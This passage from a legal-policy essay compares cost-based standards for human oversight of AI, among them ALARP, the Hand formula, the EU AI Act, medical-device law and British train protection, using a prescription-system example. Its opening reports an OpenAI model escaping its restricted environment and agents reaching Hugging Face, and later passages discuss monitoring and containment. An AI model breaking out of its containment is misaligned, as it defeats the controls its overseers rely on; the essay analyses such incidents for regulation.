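OpenAI stopped work twice, each time briefly, and then resumed. A company that has paused for two weeks can hardly claim that pausing is impossible. This is good evidence that a pause is feasible, but the test also depends on how large the risk appeared when the company was deciding, and an incident can suddenly change that estimate.

Suppose an AI developer believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that its training will cause a £1 billion accident. An 11-day pause removes about 3% of a year's risk, which is worth £30,000. If the developer may refuse a precaution only when it costs more than 10 times its benefit, it could refuse a pause that cost more than £300,000. The developer then discovers that a model has found a way out of its restricted environment, and puts the chance of the accident over the next 11 days at 1 in 100. The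 same pause is now worth £10 million, and the developer may have to spend up to £100 million on it. A pause costing between £300,000 and £100 million could therefore be required only after the discovery, even though it was equally feasible before.

The main question is therefore what the company knew, or should have known, before the incident. OpenAI was already treating one of its models as highly capable in cybersecurity in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But *Edwards* requires the comparison to be made as of a time before the accident, and a signal that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds at the time. A court would need to see which signals reached people who could act on them.

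There is a stronger case that OpenAI should have narrowed its models' access earlier. A pause delays all the research it covers, whereas an offline copy of the web lets most of that research continue. If the live internet was unnecessary for training in October, it was probably unnecessary in June as well, so the case now depends on how much the offline version cost to build. OpenAI could also have extended the monitoring to every run that used tools without pausing.

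Treating a pause as an admission of earlier fault would also discourage companies from pausing. HSE avoids a similar problem by declining to enforce a voluntary standard just because a few companies have adopted it. A court could use the pause as evidence that stopping was feasible and rely on other evidence of the risk.

A lawsuit may bring out some of that evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and that the company put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and a Californian court would not apply the British test. But if the other incidents happened before July and managers knew about them, it would be much harder to argue that the danger became clear only when the agents reached Hugging Face.

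## Other legal standards compared with reasonable practicability

A designer who sells the prescription system outside Britain must meet other rules on how much care is enough. Some require less oversight than the British test and some require more. A few set a fixed minimum, and the designer cannot argue that meeting it would cost too much.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the usual basis for accident claims in Britain and the United States. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) lists four factors that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what the precautions cost, and how far they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Judges rarely put exact figures on these factors and mainly try to avoid precautions that are obviously disproportionate to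 the risk, whether too weak or too demanding.

The best-known formula comes from an American dispute about staffing. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking precautions (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when:

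B < P × L

The court decided that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours in daylight.

The Hand formula works like the British test with a disproportion factor of 1, so for the prescription system it requires only Option A. The log and stop switch cost half the value of the deaths they prevent, but moving from A to B costs 1.75 times the value of the deaths prevented, and C is even worse value. If the system made twice as many dangerous errors, moving to B would cost 0.9 times the value of the deaths prevented, and the formula would also require one reviewer.

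The formula compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it would prevent, not with the total expected loss. With no oversight, the system's expected loss is 0.2 deaths a year, or £400,000. Option B costs £300,000 and prevents only half of those deaths, so it saves £200,000, which is less than its cost. Using the full £400,000 would wrongly make B appear to save more than it costs.

In negligence, courts also count costs that British regulators exclude, which favours the designer. The usefulness of the activity matters, so the £320,000 for slower service in Option C counts even if it represents patients' time and costs the company nothing. The designer also benefits because the person suing usually bears the burden of proof, as in *Latimer*.

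### When the reviewer cannot see what the AI sees

Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the burden (B) in the Hand formula is often impossible to define for human oversight. He gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from pixel patterns too subtle for humans to see. A doctor cannot see these patterns to verify the result, so B "effectively approaches infinity". The formula then either gives no useful answer or implies that the hospital is not negligent, because no expected loss could exceed an unlimited burden.

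Htin worries that the blame will then fall on the reviewer. He describes the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after it failed to classify her correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide. Htin calls people in this position a "liability sponge". Their job makes lapses of attention likely, but the company that designed the job escapes much of the blame.

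The unlimited burden applies to only one precaution, the doctor's unaided check of the AI's conclusion. The hospital could instead require a biopsy before treatment, which has a finite burden that a court can compare with the harm it prevents. The argument therefore shows that looking at the same image again is a poor precaution, but the hospital must still consider others.

Htin proposes defining the burden as the cost of processes that a court can verify. Operators would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do and train reviewers to handle the system's failures. Developers would have to show that the system was robust. If it caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume negligence unless the developer had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Operators and developers would both have to monitor the system after release and report failures.

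The effect of these processes on safety still has to be calculated. One of Htin's proposals is "friction", making reviewers work through a case themselves to counter automation bias. For example, a judge might have to enter reasons before seeing an AI's risk score. Suppose reviewers of repeat prescriptions had to choose a dose before seeing the one the system approved, and this raised detection from 75% to 90% but lengthened each check from four minutes to six. One reviewer could then check only 44% of approvals instead of 66%, and would catch 39% of the dangerous errors instead of 49%. Two reviewers would catch up to 79% instead of 75%. Friction would make Option B more dangerous and Option C slightly safer, so a court would need to know how many reviewers were on duty before calling its absence negligent.

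The protection for developers who follow a standard has a similar weakness. Htin's examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards institute. The framework describes how an organisation should manage risk but not how many people should check its decisions. A developer could document every step of it and still design a system that one reviewer could not supervise. If the burden is the cost of complying with the framework, nobody has to compare a second reviewer's wages with the deaths that reviewer would prevent.

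### "As far as possible" and "as far as technically feasible"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act used much stricter wording, requiring providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the text was still under negotiation, thought this left no room to consider cost.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to cover only risks that design or technical information could "reasonably" reduce. The European Parliament proposed replacing "possible" with "technically feasible" and asked that any remaining risk be "reasonably judged to be acceptable".

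The final Act combines parts of the Council's and Parliament's texts. Article 9(3) adopts the Council's limit, so providers deal only with risks that they can reasonably reduce through design or information. Article 9(5), which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces, adopts Parliament's "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" from its requirement that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". A designer can argue from Article 9(3) that cost matters, but a regulator can reply that lawmakers left out a proposed reasonableness test for the remaining risk.

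Taken literally, both "possible" and "technically feasible" require at least Option C. They probably also require a second check of every approval, which four reviewers on duty could provide. If the second reviewer is as good as the first and works independently, the pair will miss only one dangerous error in 16, leaving about 0.01 deaths a year instead of 0.05. The two extra reviewers cost £560,000 a year, or 7.5 times the value of the deaths they prevent, so even the British test would require them if the factor is 10. The British test would let the designer refuse a third check, which would cost another £560,000 a year, about 30 times the value of the deaths it prevented. The European words, read literally, would require the designer to support a third check and then a fourth.

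The final text limits this problem by applying "technically feasible" only to the system's design and development. The designer would have to build the 30-minute hold and a good screen for reviewers. Staffing is one of the control measures in Article 9(5), which providers adopt "where appropriate".

### The medical-device rule

The Commission's phrase closely follows European legislation on medical devices, which limits how far manufacturers must reduce risk. The Medical Devices Regulation defines "as far as possible" to mean as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Guidance on the related international standard gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue. The manufacturer does not have to reduce the unit's power below the effective level, because doing so would reduce some risks but make the unit useless. Article 9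 of the AI Act contains no such definition.

Manufacturers have had less success with arguments about cost. The 2009 version of that standard treated "as far as possible" much like ALARP. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European version then required manufacturers to reduce risks "without there being room for economic considerations".

The prescription system might count as a medical device, because it helps to decide patients' treatment. Under the strict rule, its designer could not cite the £900,000 cost of Option C, but could still cite harm to patients while they wait. The designer could refuse a hold much longer than 30 minutes, because it would worsen the balance by delaying more medicine while catching almost no more errors. With enough reviewers, the second check would add little delay, so the designer would have to support it.

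According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, this rule caused confusion. The organisations that certify medical devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients to put their economic analysis in a separate document, so that they could keep weighing costs without the certifier seeing it. Manufacturers now show that they have done enough by pointing to the "state of the art", a term so vague that it seems in effect to mean current good practice in the industry.

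### The cotton dust case

In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v Donovan* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that "feasible" in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 means "capable of being done". The Act tells the government to set the limit on a toxic substance that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the federal safety agency set strict limits on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis in textile workers. The textile industry argued that the agency should have weighed the benefits against the costs. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to three, holding that Congress had already put workers' health above every consideration except those that made protecting it unachievable.

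The agency had still considered whether the industry could afford the controls, and had concluded that it could. Under the American cotton dust ruling, then, a regulator can consider whether the industry as a whole can pay for a measure, but does not compare the measure's cost with its benefit. In Britain, HSE does make that comparison, and ignores whether the company can pay.

Suppose prescription services earn £10 on each approval. Option C costs up to £4.50 per approval, and the second check raises that to as much as £7.30. Option C is probably feasible, especially if all competitors must provide it and can raise their prices. The second check might not be, if a typical service needs more than the remaining £2.70 for everything else. This rule would require more oversight in a profitable industry than in a struggling one, even if their systems were equally dangerous. The ruling concerned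 limits that an agency sets for a whole industry, so it does not directly establish how a court should judge one company's design.

### The argument for reasonableness in the AI Act

Fraser and Bello y Villarino wanted European lawmakers to take cost into account openly, and they suggested ALARP as a compromise between the Commission's wording and Parliament's. They argue that if the law does not explain when a company may stop adding measures, technical standards bodies will decide, or the companies whose practices become the state of the art. In 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it would accept, a change Fraser and Bello y Villarino attribute to competition from OpenAI. If industry practice sets the legal standard, the standard may fall when a leading company accepts more risk for commercial reasons.

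They also argue that excessive precautions hurt the public by raising prices or keeping useful systems off the market. The systems with the most social value, in medicine for example, may pose the highest risks because people use them where so much is at stake. They think ALARP's bias towards safety suits AI, which has many unlikely but very serious risks.

One objection to their proposal, which they acknowledge, is that companies will settle every doubt in favour of lower costs. The prescription example supports this objection, since small changes to the inputs moved the ratio for Option C from 1.7 to 5.5. But the medical-device experience suggests that prohibiting economic arguments does not stop companies from making the calculation. Requiring companies to show a regulator their ALARP calculations lets it challenge inputs that would otherwise stay private.

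### Whether the final Act already allows for cost

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the Act's final text as already close to ALARP. He matches banned systems to the intolerable band of risk in the British scheme, high-risk systems to the middle band, and systems with light duties or none to the lowest. He reads Article 9(5) as making a remaining risk "acceptable" when reducing it further would take measures grossly disproportionate to the gain, and he treats "appropriate" measures in the same way. He also thinks the references to the state of the art make the duty stricter over time, because a risk that nobody can remove today becomes unacceptable once the industry learns how to remove it. If he is right, the European and British rules lead to the same result.

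The Act's text gives him some support. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and Article 9(4) calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the Act's requirements. But Article 9 does not mention gross disproportion, and the source he cites for that test is an article about investment risk. He also treats "as far as possible", a phrase that remains elsewhere in the Act, as equivalent to ALARP, an interpretation the Commission rejected for medical devices in 2010. Even if cost counts, Article 9 does not set the disproportion factor. Supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims, so a designer could argue for a factor of 1, which would require only Option A.

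In June 2007, the European Court of Justice dismissed a claim that the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" was incompatible with an EU safety duty. The 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with exceptions for unforeseeable or unavoidable events. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (case C-127/05), the Commission argued that Britain, then a member state, was giving employers an extra excuse that the directive did not allow. The court held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown how the British phrase fell short of what the directive required.

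The ruling helps Teichmann's argument a little, because it means an EU duty to "ensure" safety can coexist with a national law that takes cost into account. But the Commission lost largely because it had not proved its case, and the Court did not endorse the gross disproportion test. In addition, the AI Act is a regulation, which applies directly, so member states cannot add their own British-style qualification.

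### Whether rights can be weighed against cost

ALARP developed to deal with physical injury, but the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* that the risks covered by the proposed Act were threats to human rights, which are hard to quantify. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's acceptance of some remaining risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

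Suppose a lending system wrongly refuses 50 people a year because of their ethnic origin, and each refusal costs the applicant £500. A reviewer who caught all of these refusals would cost £280,000 a year, about 11 times the £25,000 of harm prevented. A designer required to spend up to 10 times the harm prevented could decline to provide the reviewer. A court hearing a discrimination claim would be very unlikely to accept that explanation.

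One response is that £500 is too low because it leaves out the wrong done to the applicant. If each refusal counted as £2,000 of harm, the ratio would be 2.8 and most factors in use would require the reviewer. But this does not answer people who object to putting any price on the right, because a high enough reviewer cost would still override it.

They face their own difficulty, because no amount of spending will find every discriminatory decision and somebody still has to decide how many reviewers to employ. The two views are compatible if the law treats a known pattern of discrimination as an intolerable risk. Once a pattern was discovered, the designer would have to correct or withdraw the system, whatever the cost. The designer could consider cost only when deciding how hard to look for undiscovered patterns. Teichmann takes a similar position. He thinks systematic discrimination would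 probably be an unacceptable remaining risk because it conflicts with an existing right, and he notes that the Act sets no numerical limits for such harms.

### What Article 14 leaves undecided

Article 14 deals with human oversight directly. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, a law firm's guide, sets out the text with the recital that explains it. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables reviewers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

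- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse its output in a particular case;
- interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state.

This list of functions is useful, but it does not specify how much time a reviewer must have or how many cases one person can supervise. "Commensurate" refers to risk, autonomy and context, not cost. "Proportionate" could include cost, but it applies only to what the provider must enable reviewers to do.

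Option A for the prescription system probably doesn't satisfy Article 14, even though it has a stop switch and a log from which staff can reverse an approval. The article also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Option A misses nine dangerous errors in ten. Option B misses half, and the article doesn't specify whether that is effective. Teichmann suggests that systems with more autonomy or greater impact need stronger measures, such as several people verifying a decision, but he doesn't say how much autonomy or impact makes them necessary.

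The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply these requirements, and technical standards may add detail. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the greater-than-expected burden of compliance partly to late standards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new timetable covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 9 and 14. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. If the prescription system were a medical device, the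 later date would probably apply. *Article 14 Human Oversight*, an independent guide to the Act, notes that the article's text has not changed since the EU adopted it, so the postponement did not make it more specific.

### Fixed minimums

Article 14(5) is more precise. For certain systems that identify people by biometric features such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The recital adds that this should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that a log of the two verifications may be enough.

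This rule also has a proportionality exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats two verifiers as disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exemption may remove the second verifier where a mistake would be most serious. But legislators decide whether two verifiers are disproportionate, so a company cannot avoid the rule with its own cost-benefit analysis.

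If the same rule applied to prescriptions, it would require the four reviewers described earlier. It would also abolish the automatic release at the end of the hold, because no approval could take effect until two people had confirmed it. The benefit depends on whether the second reviewer considers the prescription afresh. If that reviewer sees the first decision and catches only a third of the errors the first reviewer missed, the extra wages come to about 17 times the value of preventing the deaths. A log of two confirmations cannot show whether the second reviewer considered the prescription or only clicked.

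A 2017 EU regulation sets specific requirements for algorithmic trading, in which software places orders on financial markets. Investment firms must monitor their trading in real time, and their systems must generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, using a control known as a kill switch. The people who receive an alert must act "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit.

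These controls suit trading because a faulty program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times in a few minutes. They suit the prescription system less well because its ordinary errors are isolated and the system does not detect them, so it would probably not raise an alert. Under the trading rules, Option A would also need a person on duty at all hours, which would cost about as much as Option B but without a hold that gives the reviewer time to act.

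The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that use software to organise work such as food delivery and taxi rides. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive requires platforms to provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions about workers, and it requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The second duty is clear, but "sufficient" leaves open how many reviewers to employ, much as "commensurate" does. Unlike Article 14, the directive also prohibits platforms from dismissing or punishing reviewers for doing their job. This removes one reason for reviewers to approve everything, and it adds little burden for companies that had no intention of punishing them.

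Requiring a fixed number of reviewers has advantages. An inspector can check compliance quickly, the designer knows what the law requires before building the system, and nobody can escape the duty by placing a low value on preventing a death. A court also does not have to decide after an accident whether a precaution would have been worthwhile.

However, one number rarely suits every user. A rule requiring every prescription system to have two reviewers on duty would waste money at the small pharmacy described earlier. A service that handled two million approvals a year would comply with the same rule even though two reviewers could check only 13% of them.

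Tying the minimum to workload would help. A rule of one reviewer for every 12 approvals an hour would require one reviewer at the small pharmacy, two in the prescription example and 20 at the large service. A regulator could go further and require reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors, which would also address the problem of tired or badly trained staff. But the regulator would need to know what share was achievable, and a figure suitable for prescriptions might be meaningless for loans. Fixed minimums therefore work best for a narrow use with similar risks and workloads everywhere. Even then, designers should have to meet the minimum and consider whether doing more is reasonably practicable.

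### The rules applied to the prescription example

The table uses the original figures for the example and a value of £2 million for each death avoided.

| Rule | Option required | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably practicable | B with a factor of 2 or 3, C with a factor of 10 | The disproportion factor and the option used as a baseline |
| Hand formula | A | A higher error rate, which could make B necessary |
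| "As far as possible", taken literally | C, followed by more checks without limit | Nothing short of withdrawing the system |
| Medical-device rule | C, followed by more checks | Evidence that a further measure would harm patients more than it helped them |
| Article 9(5), taken literally | A design that supports C or more | Whether "where appropriate" also requires the operator to provide the staff |
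| Article 9(5), as Teichmann reads it | The same as reasonably practicable | The disproportion factor, which the Act does not give |
| Article 14 | Probably B or C | Future guidelines, standards or court decisions |
| Cotton dust ruling | C, and possibly a second check | What the industry can afford |
| Two-person verification | More than C, with four reviewers and no automatic release | An exemption in legislation |
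| Algorithmic trading rules | A, plus a person on duty at all hours | Whether errors repeat, which makes a kill switch more useful |
| "Sufficient human resources" | Probably B or C | How a court or regulator interprets "sufficient" |

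## Who decides what is proportionate

Under the British test, whether the prescription system needs one reviewer or two depends on the disproportion factor, which no law sets. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) describes gross disproportion as a case-by-case judgement for the duty-holder. A regulator may later disagree with the duty-holder, and a court may disagree with both.

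### From the design to the court

HSE expects the duty-holder to choose a design that keeps risk as low as reasonably practicable and to have evidence for that choice. Inspectors judge whether the evidence is good enough. HSE advises them to consider stepping in when a company first discusses a development, after it has ranked its options, and when it looks for further measures. For an AI system, that would mean discussing the hold and the number of reviewers before anyone writes the software. Inspectors should also explain how much of a design they have examined, because a company might otherwise assume that HSE had approved all of it.

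Most duty-holders do not need anyone's approval before they start. The main exception is where the law requires a safety case, a written argument that the company must present to HSE and that HSE must accept as adequate. HSE uses this approach for complex installations made up of interdependent systems, and where a major accident is possible. Railways came under safety case regulations in 1994.

Where a safety case is required, the company has to act first by persuading HSE, rather than HSE having to find the weakness in a design and then use its powers. Britain has no such requirement for AI systems as a class, although a model, its monitoring software and its reviewers are interdependent in the way HSE describes.

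### The reverse burden

In a criminal trial, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. The prosecution must first prove that the accused owed the duty and that somebody was exposed to a risk. The accused must then prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable on the balance of probabilities, meaning that this is more likely than not. For most other crimes, a jury that has a reasonable doubt must acquit.

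The prosecution does not even have to identify what the accused did wrong. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a dumper truck tipped over and buried its driver, Shaun Riley, in soil. Nobody saw the accident or established its precise cause, according to *R v Chargot*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The House of Lords upheld the convictions and, according to SHP's *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008), ruled that the prosecution need not prove specific acts or omissions where somebody has been injured. An AI operator could therefore be convicted over a fatal error that nobody can explain.

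The prescription example shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose the designer refused Option C, and the court thinks a factor of 5 is right. C's ratio against Option A is 3.4, but changing the inputs moved it between 1.7 and 5.5. The designer has to show that the true ratio was probably above 5, and cannot. If the prosecution instead had to make the jury sure that the ratio was below 5, the same range would probably lead to an acquittal.

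### How the courts have defended it

The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) gives the history of the rule. The leading case, *R v Davies*, concerned the owner of a plant hire firm whose subcontractor died when a reversing digger crushed him. The court accepted that section 40 cuts into the presumption of innocence, because a jury may convict while it still has a reasonable doubt. It gave several reasons for upholding the section anyway:

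- People who choose to run a business in a regulated field accept the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution still has to prove the duty and the exposure to risk.
- The defendant knows the relevant facts or can easily find them.
- Without the rule, trials would focus on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done. In complicated cases, the prosecution might fail because only the defendant had the expertise.
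- The defendant did not face prison.

The last reason ceased to apply in 2008, when Parliament introduced prison sentences of up to two years for these offences. A barrister writing in Albion Chambers' *Health & Safety bulletin* (2010) suggested that the decision in *Davies* was therefore open to challenge.

The challenge came in the 2021 case, in which a nursing home resident had died after scalding water entered her bath. The company's barrister argued that reasonable practicability was part of the offence and not a separate defence, so the defendant should only have to raise the issue and the prosecution should then have to disprove it. He said HSE had ample powers to investigate, both sides usually called expert witnesses, and prosecutors already told juries what the defendant should have done.

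The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had approved *Davies* in *Chargot* after prison sentences were introduced, so the lower courts had to follow it. The court found nothing disproportionate in the rule but did not answer the practical arguments one by one.

For AI, the argument from expertise is convincing when the defendant is the designer, who has the test results, the logs and the people who built the system. It is much less convincing when the defendant is a small pharmacy that bought the system and cannot measure how often the model makes dangerous errors. The pharmacy would have the same burden of proof but would depend on whatever information the designer had given it.

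### Automatic train protection

Britain's best-documented argument over who decides what is proportionate concerns automatic train protection (ATP), which brakes a train if the driver passes a red signal or goes too fast. ATP has a machine correcting people rather than people overseeing a machine, but the argument over cost is the same.

In December 1988, a crash near Clapham in London killed 35 people. Sir Anthony Hidden QC led the public inquiry, and his report recommended ATP (number 46 of 91 recommendations, by The Independent's count). ATP would not have prevented the Clapham crash, but according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, an account in the rail regulator's archive, that crash and a fatal one at Purley three months later prompted the industry to consider it.

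Hidden put the cost at £140 million and also recommended that British Rail, the state-owned operator, work out the costs and benefits of any system it installed. British Rail tested ATP successfully on two lines. The trade magazine StrategicRISK reports that fitting the whole network would have cost about £750 million and saved about 50 lives, or roughly £14 million per life. The official value of preventing a fatality was then £784,000, about one-eighteenth of that.

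British Rail and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the track, advised the government that the costs far outweighed the benefits. The Health and Safety Commission, which then supervised HSE, agreed and said other safety spending would save more lives. Hansard (1996) gives the Commission's conclusion as "not reasonably practicable". In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament he accepted this advice in full. Hansard (1995) records that ATP would have prevented only about 3% of railway casualties, excluding trespassers and suicides. Mawhinney kept ATP on the two trial lines, said it should be standard on new high-speed lines, and asked for proposals on the parts of the network where protection might be worth the money.

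In September 1997, a crash at Southall in west London killed seven people. In October 1999, another at nearby Ladbroke Grove killed 31. In both cases, a driver had passed a red signal. Railway Gazette reports that the Great Western train in each crash carried ATP equipment but was running with it switched off. At Southall, the Great Western train was the one that passed the signal, so the 1995 decision was not the reason it was unprotected. The company could have trained its drivers and used the equipment it already had for a small fraction of £750 million. After Ladbroke Grove, operators on the trial lines used ATP almost all the time.

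The train that passed the signal at Ladbroke Grove belonged to Thames Trains, which had decided in 1998 not to fit ATP. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, criticised the company's driver training but found its decision on ATP "reasonable", according to Railway Gazette. BBC News (1999) quoted Andrew Evans, a transport safety specialist, as saying after the crash that the 1995 decision was still correct. The mother of a man who died at Southall told BBC News that she wanted the new equipment everywhere.

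### The cheaper system

By then the government had chosen an alternative, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which stops trains at selected red signals and checks their speed on the approach but does not supervise them continuously. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* describes it as a simple, cheap system meant to fill the gap left by the 1995 decision. The government put regulations requiring it before Parliament on 10 August 1999, eight weeks before Ladbroke Grove. Official cost estimates were £193 million for the track and £50 million for the trains. Engineers expected TPWS to prevent about 70% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals.

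*The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) compares both systems with positive train control, the American version of ATP. Evans divides all the benefits by the cost, but the fourth row of the table follows the regulators' rule of subtracting savings from the cost and comparing the result with the safety benefit.

| | ATP in Britain | TPWS in Britain | Positive train control in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
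| Cost over 20 years | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Savings on damage and disruption | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
| Ratio of net cost to safety benefit | 18 | 8.6 | 27 |
| Decision | Rejected | Adopted | Adopted |

With a factor of 10, the highest in common use, TPWS is compulsory and ATP is not. The comparison favours TPWS, because Evans discounted the ATP figures at 8% a year but did not discount the TPWS figures. Without discounting, and with British Rail's cash estimate of £759 million, the ratio for ATP is roughly 15, which is still above 10.

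Evans points out that nobody had to settle whether TPWS was reasonably practicable, because the regulations required it anyway. HSE's assessment of TPWS valued each death prevented at £2.65 million, about twice the figure Evans used. Using HSE's value would cut the cost-benefit ratio to about 4. HSE later stopped encouraging a higher value for rail than for roads. Hansard (2002) attributes the change to research on what people would pay to reduce risk and to expert evidence at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

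Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, then held a joint inquiry into train protection. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that they asked for regulations requiring full ATP by 2008 wherever trains exceed 160 km/h. The industry team planning the new system opposed that timetable. HSE's *Train Protection*, a review of the team's economics, agreed with this objection but found that the team's analysis seriously overstated or understated important effects. The inquiry had expected the interim system, TPWS, to last ten years at most, but Railway Gazette describes it as still the most common system in Britain, fitted across about 40% of the main network and responsible for a 60% cut in the risks it addresses.

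By early 2012, when Evans was writing, Britain had had no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents since the railways finished installing TPWS, the cheaper system. That record supports the 1995 advice that other spending would give better value, but the installation took until 2003, and 31 people died at Ladbroke Grove in the meantime.

### The rail regulator's 2025 review

In 2024 the rail regulator, ORR, began examining how railway companies judge cost. It spoke to 22 train operators and to train owners, consultants and trade unions. ORR found that most companies test reasonable practicability before they spend money on safety, but do so inconsistently. About half gave an example of a cost-benefit analysis with figures. Some said they lacked the skills to do one, and others said that few senior managers understood the test. Concern for reputation often drove decisions.

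Few operators had a standard disproportion factor. Transport for London and ScotRail both use about 3. ScotRail applied it when deciding how to respond to recommendations after a train derailed at Carmont. ORR considers that a risk of several deaths in one event, such as a derailment, justifies a higher factor. A company that used 10 might have had to adopt measures that ScotRail could refuse.

ORR does not routinely check such decisions. It monitors companies' overall safety performance and takes enforcement action when it finds a breach. The review also led ORR to withdraw its own cost-benefit guidance, because companies were getting advice from ORR, HSE and the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). ORR said all the guidance was consistent and correct, so the withdrawal did not change the rules, but railway companies would get their main explanation of them from RSSB, an independent body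 whose members include train operators and suppliers.

*Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reported on progress for ORR a year later. RSSB had updated its guidance, and about 400 people had registered for its online course. Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack, had used a new cost-benefit tool on three sets of recommendations from accident investigators. It accepted the two on managing trees and plants beside the track. It rejected the third, on changes to existing TPWS equipment after a collision at Salisbury, as not reasonably practicable. So a duty-holder is still making the first judgement on train protection. ORR is also considering how inspectors could use cost-benefit analysis where no benchmark exists, as is the case for AI oversight.

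### Who judges AI oversight now

In Britain, HSE regulates AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces HSE inspects. As a market surveillance authority, it also checks machinery that uses AI and is sold for workplaces. Its position has become a little firmer. In September 2025, HSE said it "expects" a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety, while its current page says legislation requires one. HSE does not cover wrongly refused loans, and other regulators oversee most patient care.

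HSE wants AI risk to be "no longer novel" and companies to manage it like any other risk. That depends on benchmarks, which HSE is helping to develop. It also plans to research cognitive offloading (people's habit of leaving their thinking to a machine) in high-hazard industries. The results could help an inspector challenge a designer's claim about how many errors reviewers catch.

In the EU, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance with the AI Act. National market surveillance authorities can ask for a provider's documents and order it to correct or withdraw a system. Standards bodies may have more influence over the amount of oversight, because the Act presumes that a provider who follows an official European standard complies with the requirements the standard covers. An authority that thought the standard allowed too few reviewers would have to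 overcome that presumption.

American arrangements rely more on auditors. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that give auditors a role in checking AI developers. The voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed that September also provides for an outside auditor. Auditors usually compare what a company does with a written standard. If that standard is the company's own safety framework, an auditor can report that the company broke its promises but has no basis for saying it promised too little.

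For the most capable models, developers still make most of the decisions. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve some of its risk reports, and OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume training in 2026. At both companies, the people who estimate the risk work for the organisation that would pay to reduce it.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before frontier training. Developers would then make their safety argument before creating the risk, as railway and other safety case laws require. The proposal's effect would depend on who could reject the case. A developer that approved its own safety case would have better records, and perhaps think more carefully, but could still choose the factor that suited it. A regulator with the power to reject the case could require the developer to use a different factor or consider more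 options.

A safety case written before training also has less evidence to draw on. HSE recognises that early in any design there may be little information for comparing options. Before training, nobody can test the finished model, but a developer can test how well its computers are isolated, how much its monitoring covers and how long it takes to stop a run. In a useful safety case, the developer would argue that these measures limit the harm even if the model is more capable or less obedient than expected.

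### The dispute over legitimacy

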